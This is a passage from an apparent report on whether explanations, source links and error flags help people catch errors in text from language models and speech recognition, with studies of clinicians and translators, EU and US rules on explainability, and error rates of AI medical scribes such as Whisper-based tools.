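| Avoiding aspirin and similar painkillers | Mild | 31 | 23 |

The labels were part of the problem, because the model reported that the Chinese kept all or most of the meaning for seven of the nine riskiest translations. With a back-translation, physicians could see that the English had come back garbled. This doesn't always work, because the second translation can undo an error in the first.

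Physicians with quality labels did better on the adequate translations, and those with back-translations did better on the inadequate ones. Back-translation may therefore have made physicians more suspicious of all translations, including good ones. That could still be worthwhile in a hospital if rejecting a good translation only means calling an interpreter. The physicians had more confidence in the quality labels as a clinical tool (2.6 out of 5, compared with 1.6 for back-translation), so a hospital that relied on their opinion would choose the labels, which let more of the dangerous errors through.

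Ki and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 73 people who spoke English but little or no Spanish. The participants decided whether 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 advice were safe to share with a neighbor. Half of the translations were safe, and the others contained planted errors that made them unsafe. Each participant judged a translation without help, then again with one of four aids:

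| Aid | Right decisions with the aid | Right decisions changed to wrong ones | Rated helpfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights on suspected errors | 64.7% | 10.0% | 3.83 |
| Written assessment by a language model | 69.3% | 13.3% | 4.39 |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% | 4.39 |
| Table of questions and answers | 76.5% | 7.8% | 4.39 |

For the table of questions, a language model wrote questions about the English text and answered each one twice, from the original and from the back-translation. Participants could see at once where the two answers differed. They rated the written assessment as helpful as the table, although the assessment led them to abandon a correct decision nearly twice as often. The highlights marked words in the Spanish text, which participants couldn't read, so the poor result for highlights is weak evidence of how well they would work for readers who know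 Spanish.

Back-translation improved overall decisions in this study but not in the physicians' study. The planted errors may have been easier to see after translation back into English than Google Translate's own mistakes were, though neither experiment tested this. In both studies, people caught errors best when they could compare two texts themselves. None of the aids explained why the translation system had made a mistake.

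### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared explanations directly with source text. They asked 80 crowdworkers, 16 in each of five conditions, to judge the truth of claims written to be hard to check. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them false. The source text consisted of Wikipedia passages, and ChatGPT wrote its explanations from the same passages.

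People judged claims correctly 59% of the time with only the claim, 73% with the passages and 74% with an explanation. They took 1.0 minute per claim with an explanation, compared with 2.5 minutes with the passages. But ChatGPT's explanations reached the wrong verdict on 22% of the claims, and the 74% average doesn't show how accurate people were on those claims.

| What people saw | Right when ChatGPT's explanation was right | Right when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong |
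|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against the claim | 73% | 56% |

People did worse with a wrong explanation than with no help. Adding the passages didn't reliably fix this, even though people who saw both took 2.7 minutes per claim and so presumably read the passages. Presenting arguments on both sides prevented most of the harm, but it also removed much of the benefit of a single explanation in cases where that explanation would have been right.

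Explanations could still produce more right decisions overall if the model were accurate enough. With the percentages in the table, they overtake passages once the model is right about 70% of the time. If it were right 99% of the time, people would be right about 86% of the time with explanations and 79% with passages. They would nevertheless go along with 65% of the wrong explanations, and in a hospital those are the cases that matter. (A better model would also make different mistakes, so the percentages might not hold.)

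In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of explanations from that of sources. In their experiment, 308 adults in the United States each answered eight two-choice factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They saw responses from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The table gives the percentage of people who chose the same answer as Theta.

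| Theta's response | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2 | 78.2 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9 | 76.9 |

Agreement with wrong answers was high even without an explanation because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Explanations increased agreement whether Theta was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Without sources, people rated how well Theta justified its answer at 5.52 out of 7 when the explanation supported a right answer and 5.51 when it supported a wrong one.

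However, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who did click were right only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't click. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may simply have been more careful.

Contradictions in an explanation sometimes helped people reject a wrong answer. One of Theta's responses stated that Brazil had more than two-thirds of South America's people, then gave figures of about 213 million out of 430 million. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained such contradictions and 83% of those whose explanations were consistent. Si and colleagues found that contradictions were the most common reason people gave for correctly rejecting an explanation. If newer models contradict themselves less often, their remaining errors will be harder to notice.

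The explanations in both experiments were arguments for an answer, not descriptions of how the model had reached it. People may not make that distinction. Kim and colleagues interviewed 16 ChatGPT users, and nine thought its explanations described, at least to some extent, how it had reached its answers.

Pointing to evidence can make people more likely to accept an answer, as an argument can. In *HoT* (2025), a language model highlighted the facts from the question that it used in its reasoning. The 63 students who checked its answers were about 15 seconds faster with highlights, but also more likely to accept the answers.

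### Professionals who check generated text

Professional translators who correct machine translations do a job much like that of a doctor checking a summary. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 24 professionals corrected machine translations of the same English texts into Italian or Dutch. Some saw no highlights. Others saw highlights based on a trained error detector, on the translation model's own uncertainty, or on which passages at least two of three other professionals had changed. The researchers measured uncertainty by running the model ten times with parts of the network randomly switched off and recording how much each word's probability varied.

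The researchers planted 13 critical errors, such as an added negation or swapped numbers. Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of these errors than translators without highlights. Only the uncertainty highlights marked every planted error in both languages, but they also marked a lot of acceptable text. Translators changed no more than a quarter of the text these highlights covered.

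Highlights didn't consistently save time. Two-thirds of the translators given highlights worked more slowly on medical abstracts than they later did without them, some taking twice as long. On social media posts, the same proportion worked faster with highlights. With only six translators in each group, individual differences in speed mattered more than the highlights. Most of the translators said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, although their results on the planted errors suggest otherwise.

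Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) found the opposite mismatch in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*. Eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight heart failure patients. For some patients they had only the record, and for others they also had a generated summary with references to the source notes. The summary made no significant difference to time (9.5 minutes with it and 10.3 without) or accuracy (87% with it and 88% without). Yet all eight physicians said they were likely to use such summaries, and seven expected to save time. The study can't show whether the references themselves had any effect, because it didn't test summaries without them.

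In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026), 46 clinicians also gave a high usability score, 86 out of 100, to a summary in which clicking a sentence opened the matching line of the source note. The researchers did not test whether the clinicians caught errors. The software picked the source sentence closest in meaning to each summary sentence and classed the match as verified if the similarity reached 0.70. The false warfarin line would almost certainly pass, since the admission note contains nearly the same words.

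Source links also don't indicate which statements are most likely to be wrong, according to *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026). Flags can do this and can also point out omissions. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes missing information as the main problem with generated summaries of notes, and as harder to detect than invented information.

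*CARE* (2026) tested flags of both kinds. Three clinicians each reviewed 25 documents, with or without software that flagged doubtful sentences in the summary and important source sentences missing from it. The main measure was the share of real omissions that either the clinician had highlighted or the software had displayed:

coverage = |T ∩ (Y ∪ S)| / |T|

Here T is the set of real omissions, Y is what the clinician highlighted and S is what the software displayed. Coverage rose for all three clinicians, but this measure favors the software because it counts an omission as covered even if the clinician ignored the flag. The clinicians' own highlighting improved by 9.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Judged by labels from GPT-5, only 18% of the omission flags were correct, so a clinician would have to dismiss more than four false alarms for each real omission.

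The flags for invented content also had an unclear effect. Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, removed or rewrote 56% of the false sentences when they saw the flags and 47% when they didn't. But they edited flagged sentences no more often than unflagged ones, so the flags probably didn't cause the difference.

Professionals may trust generated text less and still not change how they use it. *PaperTrail* (2026) had 26 researchers work with generated answers about scientific papers. They trusted the answers less when the interface matched each claim to evidence than when it gave ordinary citations, but they edited the text in much the same way in both cases. The paper attributes the similar editing to time pressure, slow software and a complicated interface.

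Checking also takes up much of the time that generated text is supposed to save. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from conversations, cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. In the pilot study *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians rated 24 generated reports about as good as their own, but didn't report saving much time. They were responsible for the contents and still had to check everything.

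### From short tasks to professional work

Experiments with crowdworkers who judge trivia for a few dollars could give too pessimistic a picture of doctors, who know their field, have more at stake and can look things up elsewhere. Expertise does help, but it doesn't fully protect people from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced readers from 82% to 46%. The suggestions were classifications, so the experiment doesn't show how the radiologists would have responded to a written argument.

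Medical expertise also helps little with some errors in generated text. A pharmacist would notice an impossible dose of warfarin. But if the text says a patient takes 5 mg a day, which is an ordinary dose, the pharmacist's training wouldn't reveal that the patient had switched to apixaban. A doctor checking facts about an unfamiliar patient is in much the same position as a crowdworker checking an unfamiliar claim. The experiments with lay people are therefore probably a better guide to this kind of error than to errors that contradict medical knowledge.

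Short experiments may also overestimate how much doctors would check. In the interviews by Kim and colleagues, where a researcher was watching, people clicked on sources in 64% of the cases where sources were provided, compared with only 26% in the online experiment. A doctor on a busy ward may check even less. Participants in most of these experiments also saw far more errors than a doctor would. About a third of the translations that Mehandru and colleagues used posed at least a moderate risk, whereas an earlier audit of discharge instructions that Google Translate had translated into Chinese found a risk of significant harm in 8% of sentences. People who have read dozens of correct summaries in a row may stop looking for mistakes.

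### Attribution compared with reading the source

None of these trials gives a doctor attribution scores for a generated text and tests whether the scores help the doctor find more errors than simply checking the source would. The closest comparison is a small one in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), which introduces BLIP, a system that computes which parts of a document a model's answer rests on. Eight people checked answers using BLIP's selection, passages from an ordinary search, or the document alone. They judged that BLIP gave the right amount of information 82% of the time, far more often than the search did. When they had only the document, they often searched it for keywords.

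Those judgments are about usefulness, so they don't establish that people caught more errors. But they suggest that a reader can need different text from the model. BLIP included an earlier mention of Amazon because the model needed it to interpret "we employed 29,239 people", but the participants could work out which company the sentence meant without it. In another case, the selection was too short for a reader to tell whether a police officer had used force.

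A hospital could run the missing experiment with existing tools. Doctors would check medicine lists containing known errors, using the record alone, the record with source links, or the record with attribution scores. The researchers would need about 350 judgments of wrong lists in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the share of wrong lists that doctors reject. They would need more if each doctor made many of the judgments. *CARE* had 37 or 38 reviews in each group. Some errors would have to resemble the warfarin line, because source links and attribution could both lead the doctor to the wrong note.

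## What laws and regulators require

Regulators have had to write rules without knowing whether explanations help people catch errors in generated text. Their rules use words such as "transparent", "interpret" and "explain", which can mean different things. One rule may require a description of the whole system, including its purpose and error rate. Another may require the reasons for a single decision, or the evidence behind an output. A hospital could provide all of these for its medicine lists without knowing what happened inside the network when the model wrote "warfarin".

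### High-risk uses in the EU

The European Union's AI Act applies its main requirements to high-risk systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for, so the same language model can be high-risk in one use and not in another.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including credit scoring, the triage of emergency patients, and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. Annex I lists laws on regulated products, including medical devices. AI that is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, is also high-risk if an outside body has to assess the product before sale.

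A model that ranks emergency patients by reading their notes would therefore be high-risk. Generating a medicine list is not among the uses in Annex III, so a model that does this would be high-risk only if it were a medical device that needs outside assessment. That depends largely on the purpose its developer states. If an insurance employee refuses a treatment after reading a generated summary, that use of the summary also seems to fall outside Annex III, because the entry on health insurance covers risk assessment and pricing but not claims. If a public authority used the summary to decide who was eligible for care, the use would be high-risk.

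Some cases are borderline. In one example from the European Commission, a public authority uses AI to send personalized invitations to screenings such as mammograms. The system is high-risk if it also evaluates whether each person is eligible, but it can avoid that classification if it only identifies people who need preventive care. The Commission has not finalized its guidance on such cases. It published the *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) for comment in May.

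A system with a use listed in Annex III can also be exempt if it does not materially influence a decision, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, notes that this exemption never covers systems that profile individuals. A summary of a loan applicant's file may count as profiling if it evaluates the applicant's finances, even if the developer describes it as mere preparation.

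### An account of the system

*Article 13*, which the European Commission publishes with the 2026 amendments, requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organizations that use it, such as hospitals, to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The Act calls these organizations deployers. Developers must also supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, and any known circumstances that could reduce accuracy or create risks. "Where applicable", the instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output.

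For the medicine lists, the instructions might state that one list in 1,000 names a drug the patient no longer takes, that this mostly happens after the patient switches between similar drugs, and that the software reads only the latest 50 notes. A doctor could use these facts to interpret a list without knowing why the model produced any particular word.

Article 13 requires only an "appropriate type and degree of transparency", and the words "where applicable" would make little sense if every system had to have explanation features. This wording weighs against a possible stricter reading, that an opaque model can never be transparent enough because nobody can interpret an output without understanding how it arose.

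### People who can overrule the system

Under *Article 14*, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand the system's limitations, notice when it malfunctions, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, "the interpretation tools and methods available". If the only tool available for a language model is an attribution method whose faithfulness is doubtful, Article 14 does not clearly require the developer to invent a better one.

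Article 14 adds another safeguard for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but the safeguard does not require an explanation of the match. EU or national law can waive the two-person check for uses such as policing if it would be disproportionate.

Overseers must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The experiments with radiologists and crowdworkers suggest that awareness may not be enough. But Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, so a regulator could reasonably ask for evidence that doctors catch wrong lists. A hospital could provide that evidence, without explaining the model, by planting known errors and counting how many the doctors find.

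### The grounds of a decision

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Systems used in critical infrastructure are exempt, and other laws can add exceptions.

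The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. If a doctor relied on what such a system wrote about warfarin and the patient bled, the patient could not use Article 86 to find out why the system wrote it.

BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from Europe's main consumer organization, argues that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. Suppose a welfare office refuses a benefit after an employee reads a generated summary of the applicant's file. The office could explain that a language model wrote the summary and that the employee refused the benefit because the summary gave an income above the limit. This explanation would meet BEUC's requirement, because the applicant could then show that the income was wrong.

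If the model made the decision by itself, the office would find it harder to identify the decision's main elements. It could ask the model for its reasons, but a self-explanation may be clear and still unfaithful. Article 86 does not specify how closely an explanation must match the model's computation or how to check this. It also applies only if no other EU law already provides the same right. According to a commentary from the research program AlgoSoc, Article 86 will probably have limited practical effect, partly because the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, contains an equivalent right.

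### The postponed dates

Deployers and developers do not yet have to comply with Articles 13 and 14. The Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*), in force since July 27, 2026, amended the AI Act. The high-risk rules will apply to the uses in Annex III from December 2, 2027, and to AI in products covered by Annex I from August 2, 2028, according to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Medical devices remain subject to these rules, from the later date, according to a law firm's summary, Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026).

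The date when Article 86 takes effect is less clear. The postponement in *Article 113* covers three sections of the Act's Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so formally it has applied since August 2, 2026. However, the right to an explanation concerns only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed until December 2027. A person who requested an explanation today might therefore be told that no system yet counts as high-risk.

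Some systems may be exempt from the duties for longer. Under Article 111, which appears in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the rules cover a system already on the market when they begin to apply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such a change. Developers update language models often, so the exemption may not last long for systems that generate text, but the Article does not specify whether replacing the underlying model is always a significant change.

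### The US rule on decision software

US law makes the review of evidence a condition for avoiding regulation rather than a condition of use. Software that helps diagnose or treat disease normally counts as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees. Congress created an exception in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 for software that meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyze medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
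2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of the recommendations instead of relying primarily on them.

The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from January 29, 2026 and is not binding. It treats patient summaries and checks for duplicate prescriptions as functions that can meet the third criterion. Software that writes medicine lists could therefore qualify for the exception if it also met the other criteria, but software that advises patients directly cannot qualify.

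Two of the FDA's examples show what it means by a basis that doctors can review. One program recommends treatments for end-stage kidney disease, and the other suggests what to do after a mammogram.

| What the doctor should be able to see | Kidney program, which qualifies | Mammogram program, which fails |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, users and patients | Clearly identified | Clearly identified |
| Information taken from the record | Clearly identified, with notice of anything missing | Not adequately disclosed |
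| Development and testing | Plain description, plus the clinical guidelines it follows | Trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, but no details on whether the test data were independent |
| Reasons for this recommendation | How the patient matches the guidelines' criteria | No information on the key variables that influenced it |

The last row comes closest to requiring an explanation of the output. The kidney program follows written guidelines, so it can show the rule it applied. A language model can cite the same guideline and the same facts about the patient. Read literally, though, the phrase "key variables that influenced" would require attribution rather than a source link. However, the FDA's purpose is to let doctors use their own judgment, and the agency accepts other approaches that achieve this.

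The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) records a March 2026 town hall where an official was asked how the fourth criterion applies to large language models. The official said that software using one may qualify if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis of its recommendations, and did not mention the network's computation. The written guidance refers to AI only briefly, as one of several approaches a developer might describe, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) criticizes it for leaving AI largely unaddressed.

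Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion however well it presents its evidence, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review that evidence. A program that warns of sepsis is therefore a device. Covington notes that the FDA still has not defined when a decision is time-critical.

Software that fails the criterion stays under FDA oversight rather than being banned, and its developer may have to show that it is safe and effective. Developers can therefore either let doctors check the basis of each recommendation or have the software regulated as a device. The FDA says that some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis in practice, but it has no specific recommendations for such tests.

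### Generative models as medical devices

The FDA has not yet decided how to evaluate generative models that count as medical devices. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and took comments until October 19. The agency says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy.

The main difficulty raised in the FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices is testing. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026) quotes the agency's concern that the range of inputs and outputs may be too large to test a representative sample. AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* (2026) describes one possible approach, which is to assess a device's competence with benchmarks and then confirm the results in clinical use. Crowell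 & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards. These ideas would address the gaps in testing with more evidence about performance rather than an account of how the model works.

The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, has held a workshop on how much explanation AI devices should provide. Its *AI Airlock Explainability Simulation Report* makes recommendations for future policy but creates no new legal duties.

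### Aviation and finance

The AI Act leaves AI in aircraft mainly to aviation law, which the Digital Omnibus also amended, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* points out. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published objectives for machine learning in a 2024 concept paper, which is guidance rather than law. EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results, in suitable detail and at the right time. This definition is closer to an account of the computation than anything in Article 13 of the AI Act.

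EASA distinguishes the explanations that engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need from those that pilots and air traffic controllers need during operations. It also recognizes that applicants may not always be able to explain the system's inner workings in enough detail. They can then reduce the remaining risk in other ways, such as by monitoring the system's output and switching to a conventional backup when something goes wrong.

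Finance has a similar allowance, but it is only a proposal so far. The Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, advises financial supervisors. In *Managing explanations* (2025), its researchers Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues treat explainability broadly, as how far a firm can explain a model's output to people. They found that supervisors seldom mention explainability explicitly and mostly pursue it through rules on documentation, validation and independent review.

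Complex AI models may be unable to meet those rules, and the paper warns that explanation tools can be inaccurate and unstable. It suggests that supervisors accept a less explainable model if it performs better and the firm controls the risks. Where banks use models to calculate how much capital they must hold, supervisors could restrict complex AI to certain kinds of risk or set a minimum for the result.

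### Whether explanation is a condition of use

None of these texts makes a faithful explanation of a language model's computation a general condition of use. A hospital could satisfy the AI Act with good instructions, tested accuracy and doctors who can overrule the lists. In the United States, the developer could display the notes behind each line or seek approval for the software as a device. EASA has the most demanding definition, but it also provides an alternative for models that nobody can fully explain.

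Article 86 could still rule out some uses in practice. If a welfare office lets a language model refuse benefits by itself and cannot identify the main elements of a refusal, it cannot answer the applicant by citing documentation or average accuracy. The office could instead have an employee decide and record the reasons, or use the model only to extract figures from the file and have a short program apply the income limit. Either is an easier way to comply than waiting for better interpretability tools.

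## What happens where text-generating systems are already in use

The law rarely requires a faithful explanation, so hospitals and clinics can use language models without one, and many do. The clearest example is the AI scribe, which listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note. The main safeguard is the clinician, who should correct the draft before signing it.

### From a conversation to a note

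GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), a short report from the office that audits US federal programs, describes scribes as tools that record the conversation and write a summary for the clinician to review. The work usually has three steps:

1. A speech recognition model turns the recording into a transcript.
2. A language model picks out what is medically relevant and writes the note.
3. The clinician reads, edits and signs the note.

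Many speech recognition models now generate text token by token, as language models do, so either model can output words that nobody said. The language model receives only the transcript, so it can't check the transcript against the audio.

In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28% of physicians said they used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. That category covers more than AI scribes. The share who used AI to summarize charts, a use closer to the warfarin example, rose from 12% to 28%. In *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, Stanciuc (2026) counts 27 scribes in use in the UK, none of which regulators treat as a medical device.

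Ontario's purchasing agency scored bidders for note-writing software out of 530 points, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). The accuracy of the notes was worth 20 points, less than 4% of the total, and a presence in Ontario was worth 159. None of the descriptions of the seven criteria mentions explaining how the software produces a note.

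The agency tested accuracy by having each vendor submit an unedited note from simulated conversations. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) reports that 9 of the 20 scribes made up content and 12 recorded the wrong drug. Evaluators could see these errors by comparing the notes with the conversations, but the province approved all 20 vendors anyway. Better explanations of the models would have helped little, because the buyer already had evidence of the errors and gave it little weight.

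### How often the notes are wrong

GAO found few independent studies of AI scribes' accuracy. One of the most detailed, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), ran 142 recorded, simulated or invented consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. An AI model searched the notes and proposed 5,898 errors that it rated as important. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements. The 618 errors that remained were in 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total.

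A physician on the research team confirmed 20 of 21 of these errors in a blind check, and an outside clinician confirmed 12 of 12. But they also judged all 13 rejected errors they saw to be genuine. Either the models were too strict, or clinicians tend to agree when asked to check a suspected error.

None of the scribes had access to a patient record, so they sometimes invented names and dates that hospital software might have supplied. Without those errors, the rate falls to 24.8%.

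The standard for counting an error matters even more. One model confirmed errors in 27.8% of a sample of 115 notes when told to refute every error it defensibly could, and in 96.5% when told to judge like someone reading the note informally before signing.

Error rates also differ depending on whether researchers count sentences or notes. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Pimenta and colleagues, 2025), which Fox and colleagues cite, reports that doctors examined 12,999 sentences from generated notes and found invented content in 1.47%. Pimenta works for the scribe company Tortus AI. If a note has 25 sentences and the errors occur independently, that rate means about 31% of notes contain at least one error.

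Notes written by people contain errors too, and Fox and colleagues had no human notes for comparison. Researchers at the Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five standardized visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. Thirty raters who didn't know who had written each note scored the human notes higher for all five visits, according to UW Medicine. For a patient with back pain, the human notes averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the AI notes averaged 20.3, The Hospitalist reports. The rating scale is a weak point, because two ratings of the same notes hardly correlated in an older study that Fox and colleagues cite.

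### Links from the note to the transcript

Some AI scribes, including Abridge's, let the clinician click on part of a note to see the passage of the conversation that supports it. Like any source link, this shows what supports the text, not why the model wrote it. A model might write "No known drug allergies" only because many notes contain that line, and if the patient did say they had none, the link would still lead to the patient's words.

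The difference matters when nobody mentions allergies during a visit and the model writes the line anyway. A clinician who looks for a supporting passage will find none. An attribution method might have revealed this behavior earlier, but a developer could also find it by running the scribe on conversations that don't mention allergies.

The table applies the same idea to five errors that Fox and colleagues found. They didn't test links, so the last column is an assessment of what a link would reveal.

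| In the consultation | In the note | What a link could show |
|---|---|---|
| The patient takes ibuprofen for cramps | Nifedipine, a blood pressure drug | The line about ibuprofen, or nothing |
| The patient's answer about allergies is inaudible | An aspirin allergy | A question without an answer |
| The doctor proposes a thumb splint, then immediately chooses a wrist brace | Thumb splint applied | The proposal, and the correction if the excerpt is long enough |
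| The doctor cannot examine a rash by telephone | Examination findings that describe the rash | Talk about the rash, but no examination |
| The doctor suggests gastroenteritis | No diagnosis | Nothing, because there is no sentence to click |

The splint error is like the warfarin error, because the model recorded something that a later statement had replaced. A faithful attribution could again wrongly reassure the reader, but reading one more line of the transcript would reveal the mistake.

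An explanation would be more useful to the developer of the scribe that invented examinations. The developer could remove the heading "Examination" from the template and run the telephone consultations again. If the findings disappeared, the model had probably been filling in an empty section. This perturbation experiment could lead to a fix for every later patient, but someone would first have to notice the error by comparing a note with its consultation.

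A source link can also confirm an error that was made before the scribe wrote anything. In the simulated visits of *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, interpreters made 20 errors. One scribe repeated 11 of them in its notes and the other repeated 12. The links would lead to what the interpreter said, so only someone who understood the patient's language could find these errors, by listening to the recording.

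### Sentences that nobody said

A transcript can also contain words that nobody said. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) studies this in Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. It uses 13,140 short clips, nearly 40 hours in total, from interviews with people with aphasia (a language disorder that often follows a stroke) and a control group without it.

The researchers ran the clips through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. They looked for clips whose two transcripts differed and contained more text than a human transcript, then checked these by hand. They confirmed invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, since the method misses invented text that was the same both times.

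In one clip, a speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", and Whisper added instructions for softened butter in a mixing bowl. Across the two runs, 312 transcripts contained invented text. The researchers classed 38% of them as harmful, some in more than one category.

| Category of harm | Share of the 312 transcripts | What Whisper invented |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 19% | Killings, sexual content, stereotypes |
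| Inaccurate associations | 13% | Names, relationships, health conditions |
| False authority | 8% | Thanks to viewers, website addresses |

Whisper invented text more often for speakers with aphasia (1.7%) than for the control group (1.2%). On average, 41% of a clip from a speaker with aphasia contained no speech, compared with 15% in the control group. Koenecke and colleagues suspect that Whisper fills long pauses with text, and it did invent text more often in clips with a larger share of silence.

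If Whisper invented text in 1.4% of ten-second clips and these errors were independent, about 72% of 15-minute medical visits would contain at least one, since each visit has about 90 clips. This is only an illustration, because the 1.4% rate comes from interviews, not medical visits, and OpenAI has since improved the model. When the researchers retested the 187 clips in December 2023, Whisper still invented text in 12 of them.

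A person could find these errors by listening to the recording, without an explanation of Whisper. A clinician who sees only the finished note cannot check it this way. An invented sentence such as "She has stopped taking warfarin" could pass into the note, and a source link would lead to the same invented sentence in the transcript.

### When the recording is gone

In October 2024, the Associated Press reporters Burke and Schellmann (2024), in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, wrote that a scribe based on Whisper erased the original audio. More than 30,000 clinicians were using the tool, made by the company Nabla, whose chief technology officer said the deletion was for "data safety reasons". (Schellmann was also a co-author of the Whisper study.)

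Two days after the report, Nabla (2024) confirmed that its tool did not store full recordings by default. It said storing them would create more ethical and privacy problems than it solved. Clinicians could keep a visit's audio if their employer allowed it and the patient agreed. Nabla also said it had trained its own version of Whisper on 7,000 hours of medical conversations to suppress invented text, so the 1.4% rate may not apply to that version.

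Nabla's software splits each note into individual facts and has a language model look for proof of each one in the transcript and the patient's other information. This can catch an error that the model made while writing the note. But if the speech model invented the sentence about warfarin, the transcript would appear to prove it.

A clinician who reviews the note soon after the visit may remember what the patient said. A month later, the audio has been deleted and nobody can check the transcript against it. Nobody can explain a transcription error without the audio either, because attribution, perturbation and circuit graphs all require running the model on the original input. GAO reports that some tools may store neither recordings nor transcripts, in which case the note could not link to its source.

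### Newer speech models

Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 clips through systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, and found no comparable invented text. They concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But they had chosen those clips because Whisper failed on them, so the other systems might have failed on different ones.

Later tests suggest that other speech models have the same problem. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), whose title refers to whispered speech, tested several of them on recordings of noise without speech. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of the files. The paper's own model did so for 4.5%, but its developers had assembled the test recordings.

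OpenAI's later model, Whisper large-v3, also writes text when nobody is speaking. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that the model did so for 40.3% of the recordings in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025). *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.9% for the same model on different recordings. A medical visit consists mostly of speech, so none of these figures measures how often a current model invents sentences in a consultation.

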